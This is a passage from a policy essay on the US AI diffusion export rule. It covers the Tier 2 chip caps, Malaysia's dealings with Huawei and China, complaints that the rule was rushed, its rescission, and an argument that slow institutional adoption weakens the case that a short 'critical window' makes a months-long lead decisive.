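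BIS never enforced the caps, so they can't have directly caused Malaysia's interest in Huawei. They probably wouldn't have prevented a purchase of American chips either. At CSIS's figure of $25,000 per H100, the entire budget would have bought fewer than 20,000, well below the country cap. Malaysia wanted control, which fits CSIS's prediction better than a simple chip shortage would. The threat of caps may have strengthened that wish, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it did.

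Malaysia also sought technology from China while cooperating with the United States on chip controls, so it had not aligned itself with China. In mid-November it secured China's agreement to cooperate on AI and transfer technology, according to The Star's *Malaysia, China agree to AI, tech transfer cooperation, says PM Anwar* (2026). Two days later its trade minister said in Shenzhen that Malaysia was asking Washington to clarify new licensing requirements for AI chips. The headline of The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that the country was investigating alleged re-exports.

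The industry replies that American controls created the Chinese competition. In a September 2025 letter, ITI (2025) called the surge in China's chip production "a direct reaction" to those controls. That is plausible for the controls on China, which left Chinese companies with little choice but to buy at home. The argument is weaker against the caps on Tier 2 countries, because Huawei already had more Chinese customers than it could serve. Extra orders from Brazil or Poland would have done little to speed up its growth in 2025 and 2026.

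Oxman's fear of lost markets was therefore premature for most of the period that the caps covered, though it may become justified later. Huawei plans two new chips for 2027 and another generation for 2028, each with twice the computing power of the last. The longer the United States kept the caps, the more likely its partners would be to find a substitute, so this defence of the rule works much better for a short window than for a long one.

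### A rule issued a week before a change of government

Many objectors disliked the way the government made the rule as much as its contents. ITI had asked BIS to publish a proposal and take comments before issuing anything binding. In a letter to President Biden on 13 January, ITI and five other trade associations complained about rules made without consulting industry and wrote that such rules were "too important to be rushed or left to chance" (National Foreign Trade Council [NFTC], 2025). Nvidia said officials had drafted the diffusion rule in secret. Glueck compared the term "interim final rule" to "jumbo shrimp" and thought the rule was effectively final.

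Some large companies knew about the plan before it was published. Reuters had described it in December, and Oracle's Ken Glueck knew the draft well enough to criticise its length, its definitions and the intelligence reports it cited. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had all lobbied against it, according to Fortune. Glueck also objected that the draft would take effect 60 days after publication. The final rule allowed 120 days for compliance, although nothing shows that his complaint caused the change. Smaller companies had no comparable opportunity to respond before the rule became law.

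Officials cited the critical window in response to complaints about haste, and the 120-day comment period in response to complaints about consultation. The comment period is a fairly good answer, because it let companies object before they had to comply, much as a proposed rule would have.

But Anthropic wrote in April that Chinese companies were stockpiling chips aggressively before the 15 May deadline, and it opposed any pause because that would give them more time to do so. If Anthropic was right, the time that officials allowed for consultation also reduced the benefit of acting early.

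The timing also lowered the chance that the caps would still hold when decisive capabilities arrived. A rule that a departing government issues without its successor's agreement is less likely to last, however urgent the reasons for it. Officials had reason to hope this one would survive, since CSIS thought in February 2025 that the Trump administration would more likely than not keep the rule and expand it. But in May, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections all concern the harm the rule would have done, and BIS did not dispute that the window existed.

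### Institutions and the pace of AI's effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a more direct reason to doubt the idea of a short window. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine the pace of AI's effects more than the models' capabilities will. Kapoor and Narayanan had set out the underlying view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, two weeks before Anthropic's comment.

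Medicine is the main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still needs clinical trials, which take years because of safety risks and regulation. If AI systems in two countries found the same drug six months apart, both countries would still have to wait for trials, and the one with the faster regulator might well treat patients first.

The same reasoning applies to a lead measured in months. If a country needed ten years to put a new generation of AI to work throughout its economy, a rival that started six months later but needed only nine years would finish first. On these made-up figures, a government would gain more from improving its own institutions than from lengthening its lead. The value of p would also be small, because no single date would decide much.

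This objection is weaker against the preamble's case than against the talk of a race. A small group that wants to release a pathogen or attack a power grid doesn't have to reform a large institution first. Defenders rely on institutions to patch software and improve disease surveillance, so slow institutional change may make such attacks more dangerous. Armed forces fall in between, because they can use a new cyber weapon quickly but take years to buy equipment and retrain.

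AI research could be another exception. A company that uses AI to improve its own models can adopt each improvement within days, without waiting for the rest of society. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but doubt that it has gone very far. They report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers written by frontier AI agents in an early test of open-ended research. METR's finding that AI had sped up model development at Anthropic suggests more progress, but both results can be true, because AI can speed up well-specified tasks without being able to write a good paper alone. If AI research does accelerate sharply, a six-month lead could become decisive before hospitals or ministries had changed much.

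Kapoor and colleagues write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts". But they expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want governments to look beyond non-proliferation (stopping a technology from spreading) and make society more resilient. A policy built on a short window therefore needs a plan for using the extra time. BIS had something like this in mind when it wrote of developing safety measures for each generation, but an export rule can't produce those measures.

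Slow adoption would also make partner countries more important. If their hospitals, banks and ministries take a decade or more to adopt AI, most of the choices about whose chips and models they use still lie ahead, and the harm from offending these countries in 2025 would last longer. Resilience also depends on partners. An outbreak that starts in Brazil can reach the United States within days, and American officials would need Brazil's help to detect it.
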